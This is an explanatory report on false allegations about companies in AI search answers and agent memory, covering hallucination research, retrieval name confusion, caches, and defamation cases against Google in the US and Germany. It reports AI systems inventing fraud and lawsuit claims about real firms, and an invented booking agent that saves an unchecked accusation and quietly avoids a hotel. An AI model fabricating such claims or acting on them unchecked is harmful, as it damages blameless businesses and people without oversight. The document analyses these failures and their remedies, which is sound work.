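# Correcting false allegations about businesses in language model outputs and agent memory

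## How false allegations about companies arise in AI systems and where they are kept

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to a question or an instruction. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use them, as do AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. These systems sometimes make false and damaging claims about real companies, for example that a customer has sued the firm, that its owners committed fraud, or that its staff discriminate. A customer who reads such a claim may go elsewhere. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel, may also avoid the company, and it can do so without any person noticing.

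In an invented example, a newspaper reports that disabled guests have sued the Alder House Hotel for turning them away. The Alder Hotel, in another town, has no connection with Alder House, and nobody has sued it. Someone asks an AI search service about the Alder Hotel, and the answer wrongly includes the lawsuit. A travel company's AI booking agent retrieves the same answer, saves a note that the Alder Hotel turns away disabled guests, and stops booking rooms there. The hotel's owner hears about the answer from a customer and complains. Who can fix the problem depends on how the false statement arose and where it, or its cause, is now stored.

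### How a model composes a claim

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes. Training adjusts them until the model predicts well how text continues. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Models can reproduce some passages that occurred often in training, but the weights don't contain a list of sentences about companies that an engineer could open and edit.

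Language models often build an answer by combining separate facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found one internal step representing that Dallas is in Texas and another representing that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they replaced the Texas step with California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The same research offers an explanation for some invented answers. Claude, Anthropic's model, declines by default to answer for lack of information, but an internal signal for familiar names switches that default off. Sometimes the signal fires for a name that Claude recognises but has learned nothing else about, and Claude then gives a plausible but false answer. Anthropic's examples are people, but it seems the same error could happen with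 a hotel that has a common-sounding name.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that training leads to errors even when every training text is true. They compare writing with sorting. Mix true statements half and half with random plausible falsehoods, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a fixed threshold. The model's error rate when it writes then has a floor, which depends on its error rate when it sorts:

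$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually small after pretraining. The lower bound on the error rate is high for arbitrary facts that no pattern predicts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect a model that has only been pretrained to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Whether anyone has sued a particular small hotel, in which court and over what, is a similar kind of fact.

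Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so, as Kalai and colleagues argue, developers who tune their models for high scores end up rewarding guesses. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), drawing on earlier research, adds that a model can become more likely to produce a false continuation than the true one when its training texts state the correct fact rarely or inconsistently.

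### What retrieval adds

Many services now supplement the model's weights with retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. According to Google's guide for website owners, the company's ranking systems pull relevant pages from the search index, its stored record of the web. The model also generates related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out", to find more pages. The system then writes an answer from the retrieved pages and links to them. A question about whether the Alder Hotel suits wheelchair users might fan out into a search for disability complaints against it, and the closest match on the web could be the story about Alder House.

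Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) states that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other systems do, because they show only what good web results support. It also concedes that uncommon searches run into "data voids", where the web has little reliable information, and says that Google has tried to keep AI Overviews from appearing for such searches. Searches about small companies often run into data voids.

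Models are particularly prone to confusing names. *MES-RAG* (2025), a paper on retrieval methods, uses the term "confusion among similar entities" for cases where a search of a large collection returns similar texts about different people or firms and the model mixes them up. A model can guard against this by asking which one the user means, but models differ considerably in how often they ask. In tests reported in *Who Gets Named* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol withheld its answer to 66 of 105 Irish queries until the user cleared up an ambiguity. Three other models answered without waiting for clarification, and some of their answers were about Ohio rather than Ireland.

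### Fabricated, misattributed and repeated allegations

A fabricated allegation is a damaging factual claim that an AI system generates and that appears in none of its sources. American libel suits over AI output usually concern fabricated allegations, according to *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. The post describes a Utah man's suit against Google's parent company. He says that an AI Overview contained criminal allegations against him that appeared nowhere else, and that he lost clients and contracts because of them.

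A repeated allegation is a false claim that appears in a source and that the AI system passes on. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a harmless test of this by the podcaster Thomas Germain. He published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and named himself the winner. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. A false accusation against a competitor could presumably spread the same way.

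An allegation is misattributed when it is true or reported of one company and an AI system attaches it to another. If no source makes that link, the allegation is also fabricated. The allegation against the Alder Hotel is both, as are those in a real case from Munich. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reports that an AI Overview tied two publishers to scams by mixing in information about unrelated companies and drawing connections that none of the linked sources contained.

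A company needs to know which kind of false allegation it faces before it complains to anyone. If the system is repeating an allegation from a web page, the page's publisher can fix it. The Alder Hotel has no such page, because the newspaper's story is accurate and withdrawing it would remove a true report. A fabricated allegation may not be stored anywhere as a sentence, because the system composes it afresh each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. The Star notes that two identical Google searches, seconds apart, may also return one accurate answer and one false one. An owner therefore learns very little from checking once and seeing an accurate answer.

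### How often AI search answers go wrong

The most detailed measurement comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches on Google and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They split these into 98,020 individual factual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Human annotators rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

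The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The rate in the business and finance category was 8.6%.

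The quality of the cited sites had almost no correlation with how well the claims matched them (r ≈ 0.045). Reputable coverage may therefore not protect a company, since an AI answer can misstate an accurate newspaper report. Searches phrased as questions brought up an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, against 9.5% for other searches, so a customer who types "is the Alder Hotel accessible?" is more likely to see one than a customer who types the hotel's name.

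An answer that repeats a false allegation would still pass this test if the cited page makes the claim. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested accuracy instead, by running 4,326 Google searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews got 85% right in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, which can introduce mistakes.

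Neither test counted allegations against companies. Trending searches and quiz questions mostly concern well-documented subjects. The argument from rare facts suggests that models would make more errors about obscure firms, but these figures don't give a rate for them.

### Caches and agent notes

AI systems can repeat a false answer from a cache, which stores pages or answers for reuse to save time and money. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a "semantic" cache for developers, which returns a stored answer to any new question close enough in meaning to an old one. In benchmarks, this cut the cost of running the model by up to 86%. The cache's operator sets how long each answer stays in use, and AWS suggests 24 hours for static facts. If a travel site caches the false answer about the Alder Hotel, customers who word the question differently can all receive it, even after a new search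 would give the correct answer.

Agent memory, the notes an agent saves and rereads in later tasks, has no such expiry date unless someone sets one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* stores these notes as files. Claude checks the memory directory before it starts a task, reads the relevant files, and creates, edits or deletes files as it works. The booking agent's file might contain the line "Alder Hotel: refuses disabled guests, avoid". A month later, the agent reads that line and books another hotel without searching for anything.

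An agent's memory shapes its actions, which in turn shape what it writes to memory next. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that one bad entry in this loop can contaminate many later steps. The loop makes the note about the Alder Hotel especially hard to correct, because an agent that never books a room there never collects the experience that would contradict it.

Agents also turn single events into general rules. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on three separate days. An agent may condense these corrections into a standing preference. A summary, rule or decision based on an earlier note is a derived note. The booking agent might use its line about the Alder Hotel to compile a shortlist of accessible hotels that leaves the Alder out. Someone who later searches the memory for "Alder" will find the original line but miss the shortlist. Each round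 of summarising also tends to drop rarely mentioned details, such as the link to the original search answer. Without that link, the note loses its provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which later notes or decisions are based on it.

### Who can change what

The false claim about the Alder Hotel, or its cause, can persist in five kinds of place.

| Place | What it may hold | Who can change it |
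|---|---|---|
| Weights | Associations that make the claim likely, perhaps with no stored sentence | The model's developer, or anyone running their own copy of a downloadable model |
| Source pages and search index | The accurate story about Alder House, and any page that repeats the mix-up | Each page's publisher; the search company, for the index |
| Cached answers | The finished false answer | The cache's operator |
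| Agent notes | The original note and the notes derived from it | The agent's operator or user, and the agent itself where it has permission to write |
| Copies held by others | Screenshots, posts, articles, other agents' notes | Each holder separately |

Of these, the hotel controls only its own website. Google lets a site's owner decide whether the site may appear in AI answers, but for the Alder House story that owner is the newspaper.

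Several agents can share one memory store, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can read but not change. If the shared shortlist were in such a store, a booking agent that found proof of the mix-up could correct its own user's notes but not the shortlist.

Copies held by others can become sources for new AI answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit that put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, found that all four cited pages that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. The audit did not trace any allegation from one system to another. But if a blog publishes the false answer about the Alder Hotel, a later AI search could cite that page and repeat the fabricated allegation.

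### Correction, deletion and suppression

Correction replaces a false claim with an accurate one. Deletion removes a stored item. Suppression stops a system from stating a claim but does not change what produces it. ChatGPT's memory settings offer something close to each. According to AI Toolbox, a user can correct the memory summary, delete what it holds, or mark an item "Don't mention this again".

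Deleting a false allegation from one place does not remove copies stored elsewhere. OpenAI warns that deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and tells users to also check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. A deleted error can also return. If the travel company erases its agent's note about the Alder Hotel, the agent may search again, retrieve the same false answer and write the same note. A corrected note stating that the lawsuit concerns the Alder House Hotel, a different business, gives the agent information that contradicts the false answer.

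Suppression is often the quickest remedy. A search company could block every answer that mentions the Alder Hotel together with a lawsuit. This would leave the weights and the agent's notes unchanged, and a question that uses "complaints" or "discrimination" instead might get past the block. The block would also hide a real lawsuit if a guest ever sued the hotel.

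## Wolf River Electric v. Google and the American law it tests

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, has had a problem much like the invented Alder Hotel's. Minnesota's Attorney General had sued several other solar companies, and Google's AI Overviews wrongly named Wolf River among the defendants. In March 2025 the company sued Google for defamation, which in American law means harming a reputation by telling other people something false. Public reports show no ruling yet on whether Google is liable, so most of what follows about the company's experience is allegation.

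### The statements about Wolf River

According to the complaint, Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), employees found the claim on or around 2 September 2024 in Google's answer to a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit". The answer cited "recent news reports" and described a pending suit by the Attorney General over deceptive sales practices, including misleading promises about savings and contracts with hidden fees. Google linked to four web pages, but Wolf River alleges that none of them reported such a suit.

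| Page Google cited | What it contained, according to Wolf River |
|---|---|
| Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales | No suit by the Attorney General against Wolf River, and nothing about the company misleading customers over savings |
| Customer review on Angie's List | No mention of a suit or of hidden fees |
| Attorney General's notice of 26 April 2022 | A lawsuit involving ten solar-related parties, none of them Wolf River |
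| KROC News story of the same day | A suit against four solar sales companies and several lenders, with no mention of Wolf River |

Wolf River says its name does not appear in the Attorney General's notice or the KROC story. It does not say this about the Star Tribune article, and the Angie's List page was presumably a review of the company itself. Google's system probably combined pages about Wolf River with others about a lawsuit against different firms. If so, the allegation is both misattributed and fabricated, like the one against the Alder Hotel.

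The details changed from search to search. The complaint even records two different answers to the same search.

| Search | What Google's answer claimed |
|---|---|
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" | In one copy, a current suit with no date. In another, a 2022 suit against Wolf River and other solar companies |
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today" | A suit filed in April 2022 and still under way |
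| "Wolf River Electric sued by Attorney General" | A suit filed in March 2024 against solar lenders, including Wolf River |
| "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | A suit against solar lenders, including Wolf River, and consent judgments (court orders that the parties agree to) returning over $300,000 to consumers |
| "Wolf River Electric company legit lawsuit" | A suit, and an investigation of the company's legitimacy by legal authorities |

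The March 2024 version was also based on a real lawsuit. That month the Attorney General announced a suit against four lenders over $35 million in hidden fees on nearly 5,000 solar loans. Wolf River doesn't lend money. Google's answers had linked the company to two lawsuits, so correcting only the claim about the 2022 suit would have left the other in place.

Wolf River alleges that Google's autocomplete, which suggests searches as a user types, offered several phrases that combined the company's name with "lawsuit". Many customers would not otherwise have thought to search for a lawsuit. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches that are common or trending. If so, customers who read the false claim and then searched for the lawsuit may have made the suggestions more likely to appear for others.

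One answer also advised readers who felt misled to consider complaining to the Attorney General. Wolf River alleges that several customers did, so the false claim about a government lawsuit may have prompted their complaints. On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user repeated the claim as fact, and Wolf River says its competitors used it too.

Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that four officers of Wolf River Electric joined the suit. In an amended complaint, the company alleges that Google's answers also named each of them as a target of the Attorney General. An overview about Justin Nielsen, a co-founder, described him as a defendant in the lawsuit against Brio Energy, one of the firms in the KROC story. According to the amended complaint, other answers accused the chief executive of tricking customers into signing contracts and said that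 he and his companies could no longer operate in Minnesota.

### The losses the company claims

Bensinger reports in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* that Wolf River's sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the staff that, according to Google searches, the company had settled a lawsuit with the Attorney General, but there had been no such lawsuit.

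The complaint lists specific losses from the first half of March 2025. One customer ended a $39,680 contract and mentioned lawsuits that came up on Google. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claim was false. A non-profit withdrew from a $147,400 solar project and a lighting project worth about $26,600, citing several lawsuits with the Attorney General's office.

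These items add up to about $390,000, much less than the company's overall figures. In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, so the $24.7 million would have had to build up in eight months or less. Wolf River will need to show how many customers it lost because of the overviews rather than because of prices, competitors or the real complaints about solar sales in the state. The cancelled $150,000 contract is good evidence of this, because the company says the customer named the Google statements as the reason. The non-profit's quoted message is weaker evidence because it mentions lawsuits but not where the non-profit had read about them.

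### The return to state court

Wolf River filed the case in a Minnesota state court, and Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. A defendant can do this when the parties are citizens of different states and the dispute involves more than $75,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* explains that large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because they fear local bias and partly because federal judges are more likely to dismiss cases early.

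A defendant has 30 days to move a case to federal court once it has a document showing that the case qualifies. Google received the $24.7 million letter on 14 March but did not file until 9 June. It argued that the 30 days had not started in March, partly because an appeals court had once found a different settlement letter too vague to start the period. Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that this letter stated a specific loss and sent the case back to state court in January 2026. He decided only which court should hear the case, and public reports show no later decision.

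### The other American cases

Bensinger counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in about two years. Wolf River's appears to be the main one brought by a company, since the plaintiffs in the better-known cases are individuals.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Era*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the court did so even though the output was indisputably false.

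The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI products that falsely linked him to sexual assaults, a shooting and the 2021 Capitol riot, among other things. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judge refused in an opinion of 24 July, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and considers only whether success is possible, so the decision shows that such a claim can go forward but does not establish that Starbuck will win.

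James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He had in fact served 17 months for a marijuana offence. On 14 September 2026 a federal judge granted two of Google's requests to dismiss and denied two others, according to *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The judge also allowed Keene to revise his complaint, which he did in October.

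Only the Georgia court has weighed evidence, and it ruled for the AI company. The Delaware and Illinois courts ruled before the parties had to hand over documents or question witnesses. Wolf River's case has not produced even an early ruling of that kind.

### A false statement of fact

Details vary by state, but a company suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about it to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused it harm.

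It is easy to check whether the Attorney General sued Wolf River, because court records list the defendants. Other parts of Google's answers are less clear. One answer said some homeowners had called the company's sales tactics "predatory", which is closer to opinion. It also mentioned complaints on the company's Better Business Bureau page and an average employee rating of 4.0 out of 5, both of which may be accurate. A company in this position does better to list the false sentences than to demand removal of the whole answer.

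A misleading combination of statements can also be defamatory. The answer about consent judgments named Wolf River as a defendant and then described judgments against unnamed installers and lenders, but did not state that Wolf River had agreed to one. Wolf River argues that a reader would assume it was one of them, and has brought a separate claim of defamation by implication.

Google has argued that readers don't take AI Overviews as fact. In the Keene case, it described the overviews as starting points for research and pointed to a warning that AI "may include mistakes", according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on a small specialist site. A January 2026 brief, covered in the legal news service Mealey's *Google* (2026), argues more directly that ordinary users would not believe the overviews convey facts, given the disclaimers.

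The Walters ruling gives this argument some support. As Adams recounts, OpenAI presented expert evidence about the warnings users saw, and Walters did not rebut it. The journalist had also admitted that he did not trust the output, and he soon found it was false.

Wolf River Electric, by contrast, alleges that its customers saw a warning only if they clicked "Show more". The warning described generative AI as experimental and recommended consulting a professional for legal advice, but did not mention that the answer might be false. Several customers apparently believed the answer and acted on it. A journalist has a reason to check a shocking claim before publishing it, but someone who wants solar panels can call another installer and may never find out that the claim was wrong.

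Neither 2026 ruling settles the matter. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because the record did not show which warnings had appeared to which users. In Keene's case, the court treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a factual dispute. A company should therefore save screenshots of the whole answer, before and after expanding it, because a court may need to know exactly what a customer saw.

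### Publication

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. If a company's owner asks a chatbot about the company and is the only person to receive a false accusation, there is no publication. This requirement is a particular difficulty with AI output because the system may write a different answer for each user.

Starbuck's evidence on this point was thin. He alleged that two people, whom he did not name, had approached him about false claims they had seen. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that he would eventually have to name them. Starbuck also relied on a statement generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output. Adams accepted both allegations for the time being, since it was possible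 that the AI tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. The figure seems unlikely to survive a trial unless Google's records support it, because a language model can generate false statistics about itself.

Wolf River has better evidence. On 5 March 2025 a customer sent a Wolf River sales representative a screenshot of the false statement, which shows that a specific person saw it and exactly what it said.

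States also disagree about whether the reader has to believe the statement. The Georgia court in Walters considered whether the journalist had believed it. In Delaware, according to Adams, a plaintiff only has to show that the reader would understand the statement's damaging meaning. Wolf River's customers seem to have understood and believed what was said about the company.

### Fault, and why a complaint matters

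How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Under the rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may require private individuals to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

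According to the Volokh Conspiracy, Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones, partly because the company does not appear to be a public figure. But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a corporation suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. Consumer fraud in solar sales could well be such a matter, so the standard the company must meet may depend on whether Google counts as a media defendant when its model writes an answer. The four officers are individuals, so they might need to prove only negligence even if the company must prove actual malice.

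To prove negligence, Wolf River could argue that Google published a claim of government prosecution without checking it against the pages it cited. Xu and colleagues automated this kind of comparison, which suggests that Google could too. Google could reply that no check catches every error and that reasonable care doesn't require perfection.

Actual malice is harder to prove against an AI company because usually no employee has read the statement before a user sees it. The plaintiff must show the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication, and showing that the company's computers held the correct information isn't enough. In its amended complaint, Wolf River Electric alleges that Google knew its sources did not support the claim. Google's software had retrieved the KROC story, but that does not prove that anyone at Google had read it.

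Once a company has told Google that a specific statement is false, it is harder for Google to argue that nobody there knew. If the statement keeps appearing, the company can argue that Google kept publishing something it knew was false. Walters lacked this kind of evidence. He argued that OpenAI knew in general that ChatGPT could invent things, but he did not show that anyone there could have known that the output about him was probably false.

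Starbuck alleges he complained repeatedly. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 outputs in his lawsuit came after those letters. Adams held that these allegations could support a finding of actual malice, and noted that courts have also inferred it from a refusal to retract a false statement.

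Google objected that the letters were not in the record, so nobody could tell which statements they identified. Adams replied that the letters might have listed the same 22 claims. At trial, Starbuck will need to show more than that possibility. Nobody at Google would learn from a letter complaining of a false link to a white supremacist that its AI would later invent a shooting.

Keene's amended complaint covers both a repeated claim and a new one. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene says that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. In September 2026 other overviews called him a former drug "kingpin" and added a weapons conspiracy to his record. The life sentence claim is the stronger evidence of fault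 because Google had already apologised for it. Google could argue that it had no warning about the weapons claim. Its response to the amended complaint was not yet on the docket when Bot Mutiny reported in mid-October.

A complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it. Google argued that Starbuck had written to its lawyers rather than to the people responsible for its AI. Adams was not convinced that the legal department lacked that responsibility, and left the question for later. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. The judge did not require this at such an early stage, but it could become a central issue at trial. Engineers who try to correct a claim and fail are not necessarily reckless. A company would be harder to excuse if it knew its correction had failed and kept showing AI answers about the same person, when it could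 have stopped showing them for searches on that name.

Bensinger reports that Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success before it sued. The original complaint does not mention those attempts, although they could matter a great deal in deciding fault. Google had received the complaint, which quotes the false statements, by 14 March 2025, so evidence that they appeared after that date would be particularly useful to Wolf River. Another company can create the same kind of record by sending a dated letter that quotes the statement, gives the search that produced it and includes proof that it is false.

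### Damage

Courts in many states presume damage from statements that are obviously harmful, known as defamation per se. These traditionally include accusations of misconduct in a person's trade or business, and Wolf River has brought such a claim. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume damage, and Google argued that Tennessee law should apply to his case. Adams found that the case could proceed even under that law, because Starbuck had described specific fears for his family's safety and Tennessee counts emotional distress as an injury. A company cannot suffer emotional distress, so in a state like Tennessee it would need evidence of lost business or a damaged reputation.

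*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a leading Supreme Court case on damages, involved a mix-up much like Wolf River's. A credit-reporting agency told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. One of the contractor's former employees had actually filed the petition, and a teenager working for the agency had attributed it to the contractor. The Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without requiring proof of actual malice. It reasoned that a confidential credit report to five clients was not a matter of public concern.

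Wolf River may not benefit from that reasoning. A state lawsuit over consumer fraud, displayed to anyone who searches, looks much more like a matter of public concern. For such matters, *Gertz* requires a plaintiff to prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages. If Wolf River proves only negligence, it may have to rely on the losses it can document. The gap between $390,000 of itemised contracts and an estimate of $210 million would then matter a great deal.

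### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people write. Under it, a service is not the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) gives the standard example of a Google search that leads to a libellous blog post, where the victim can sue the blogger but not Google. It contrasts this with AI Overviews, where Google's own model generates the response.

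Wolf River argues that this difference is decisive. According to its complaint, Google created the false statements, which appeared only on Google's platform, and is therefore an information content provider itself. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer also argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, in the Hoover Institution discussion *Can AI Libel You?*. The statute's definition of an information content provider supports their position because it includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information.

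Google could argue that an AI Overview is a more elaborate version of the short extracts that search engines have always shown, because it draws on pages that other people wrote. This argument is strongest for a repeated allegation. If a blog falsely reported that a company had committed fraud and the overview closely paraphrased it, the blogger would have supplied the accusation. The argument is much weaker for a fabricated allegation, because no other provider supplied it. None of the four pages that Google cited reported that the Attorney General had sued Wolf River.

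Autocomplete suggestions fall in between. If they reflect what other users typed, as Google explains, those users arguably supplied the words. A phrase such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" also isn't a complete claim by itself, although it led customers to an answer that made one.

The Starbuck decision does not resolve any of this. Google argued for dismissal on publication, actual malice and damages, and accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. It did not raise Section 230, perhaps because it doubts the statute would protect it or because it is saving the argument for later.

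### What an American court can order

The usual remedy for defamation is money. A damages award may pressure Google to improve its system, but it does not by itself remove a sentence from an answer. Wolf River has therefore also asked for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) under Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and for a declaration that Google must remove the statements. It asserts in its complaint that search engines and social media companies won't remove such material without a court order.

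Under the First Amendment, American courts almost never allow a "prior restraint", an order that bars speech before a court has found it unlawful. Many courts do permit a narrow order after trial that forbids a defendant to repeat a statement the court has found false, and Minnesota's Supreme Court approved one in *Advanced Training Systems v. Caswell Equipment* (1984). Such an order usually comes late. Wolf River first noticed the claim in September 2024 and had no reported ruling on the merits two years later, whereas a Munich court has already held Google liable over false AI Overviews.

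A narrow order also suits AI output badly. An order that quoted the September 2024 answer word for word might not cover the version about a March 2024 suit against lenders. An order against any answer that combined "Wolf River" with "lawsuit" would be too broad, because Wolf River is now in a lawsuit against Google. A better order would prohibit the claim that the Minnesota Attorney General sued Wolf River in 2022 or 2024, in any wording. Google would then have to find a technical way to comply, and the court would need a way to test whether it had.

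Even a well-written order would bind only Google and those acting with it. It would not require the Reddit user to edit the post or another AI company to stop repeating its claims.

### Retraction statutes

Many state laws encourage publishers to correct mistakes by limiting the damages they owe if they do. Minnesota's statute applies to libel in a newspaper. The victim can recover only specific financial losses unless they have asked for a retraction and the newspaper has failed to publish one. The newspaper has a week to print the retraction, on the same page and in the same type as the original, under a heading in large letters.

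These rules make little sense for an AI Overview, which has no page number or next issue. A newspaper can expect many of its readers to see the next day's edition, but someone who searched for Wolf River once, read about a lawsuit and hired another installer may never search for the company again.

Texas has a broader law, the Defamation Mitigation Act, which covers electronic communications as well as print. It generally requires the victim to ask for a correction, and a victim who waits more than 90 days after learning of the statement loses the right to punitive damages. A correction counts if it is likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original. Google could perhaps meet that standard by showing a correction whenever someone searches for the company, but this would miss people who never search again. It might reach more of them by notifying signed-in users whose search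 history shows that they received the false answer. If Google only deleted the answer, these people would not learn that it had changed.

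## German court orders over false AI statements about organisations

In Germany, a company can obtain a court order against a false AI answer within months, without proving that the AI company was careless or that the answer reduced its sales. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making specific damaging claims about two publishers, which its AI Overviews had confused with unrelated businesses. The order is an interim injunction, a ban that a court can impose quickly, before a full trial. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

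### The overviews and the complaint

The first publisher sells books and magazines through its online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary, publishes mainly on technology and history. According to LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG), Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to people who typed in the shop's name.

On 20 January, Google's answer to that search began with "Yes". It described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices, connected it with two other firms, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The answer on 26 January instead gave another firm's name as an alternative name for Verlagshaus24, and described unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

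Both answers cited a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention the publishers at all.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | Searches for the shop's name with "scam" produce the two overviews |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers demand by letter and email that Google stop. Google replies the same day that it cannot process complaints sent to that address and points to an online form, which the lawyers then use |
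| 10 February | A new search produces an answer similar in its main points |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 23 April | The court holds a hearing |
| 28 May | The court grants most of the injunction |

Google argued that neither the letter nor the form showed an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other firms, and that the publishers had not explained why the remaining claims were false.

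### Why the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements

German law distinguishes between someone who harms another's reputation directly and someone who only contributes to harm done by others. An injunction requires no fault in either case, but their duties differ. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine must act against a harmful page in its results only after a specific complaint shows an obvious violation. Google said this rule also covered AI Overviews, because they merely display other people's information automatically.

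The Munich court disagreed, partly because the answers had their own wording and structure. They opened with "Yes", listed the supposed scam's features and gave advice on what to do. None of the linked pages had organised the material that way. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The court gave most weight to the claims that appeared in none of the sources. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of frequently switching between the names listed in the overview.

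This second argument applies only to fabricated allegations, but the first could apply more widely. Some of the claims resembled complaints in customer reviews, for example that the publishers ignored letters. The court held that Google had adopted these claims by basing its own statements on them, in words the reviews did not use. A German company may therefore have a case against Google even when an overview paraphrases a false allegation from a web page. A case over a short, clearly marked quotation would be harder to win, because Google would have added much less of its own.

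### The defences the court rejected

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, protects a service that hosts other people's information, as long as the service does not know that the information is illegal. The court held that Google could not use this protection because it had done more than host information. The law also allows national courts to order a host to end a violation, so a successful hosting defence would not necessarily have prevented an injunction.

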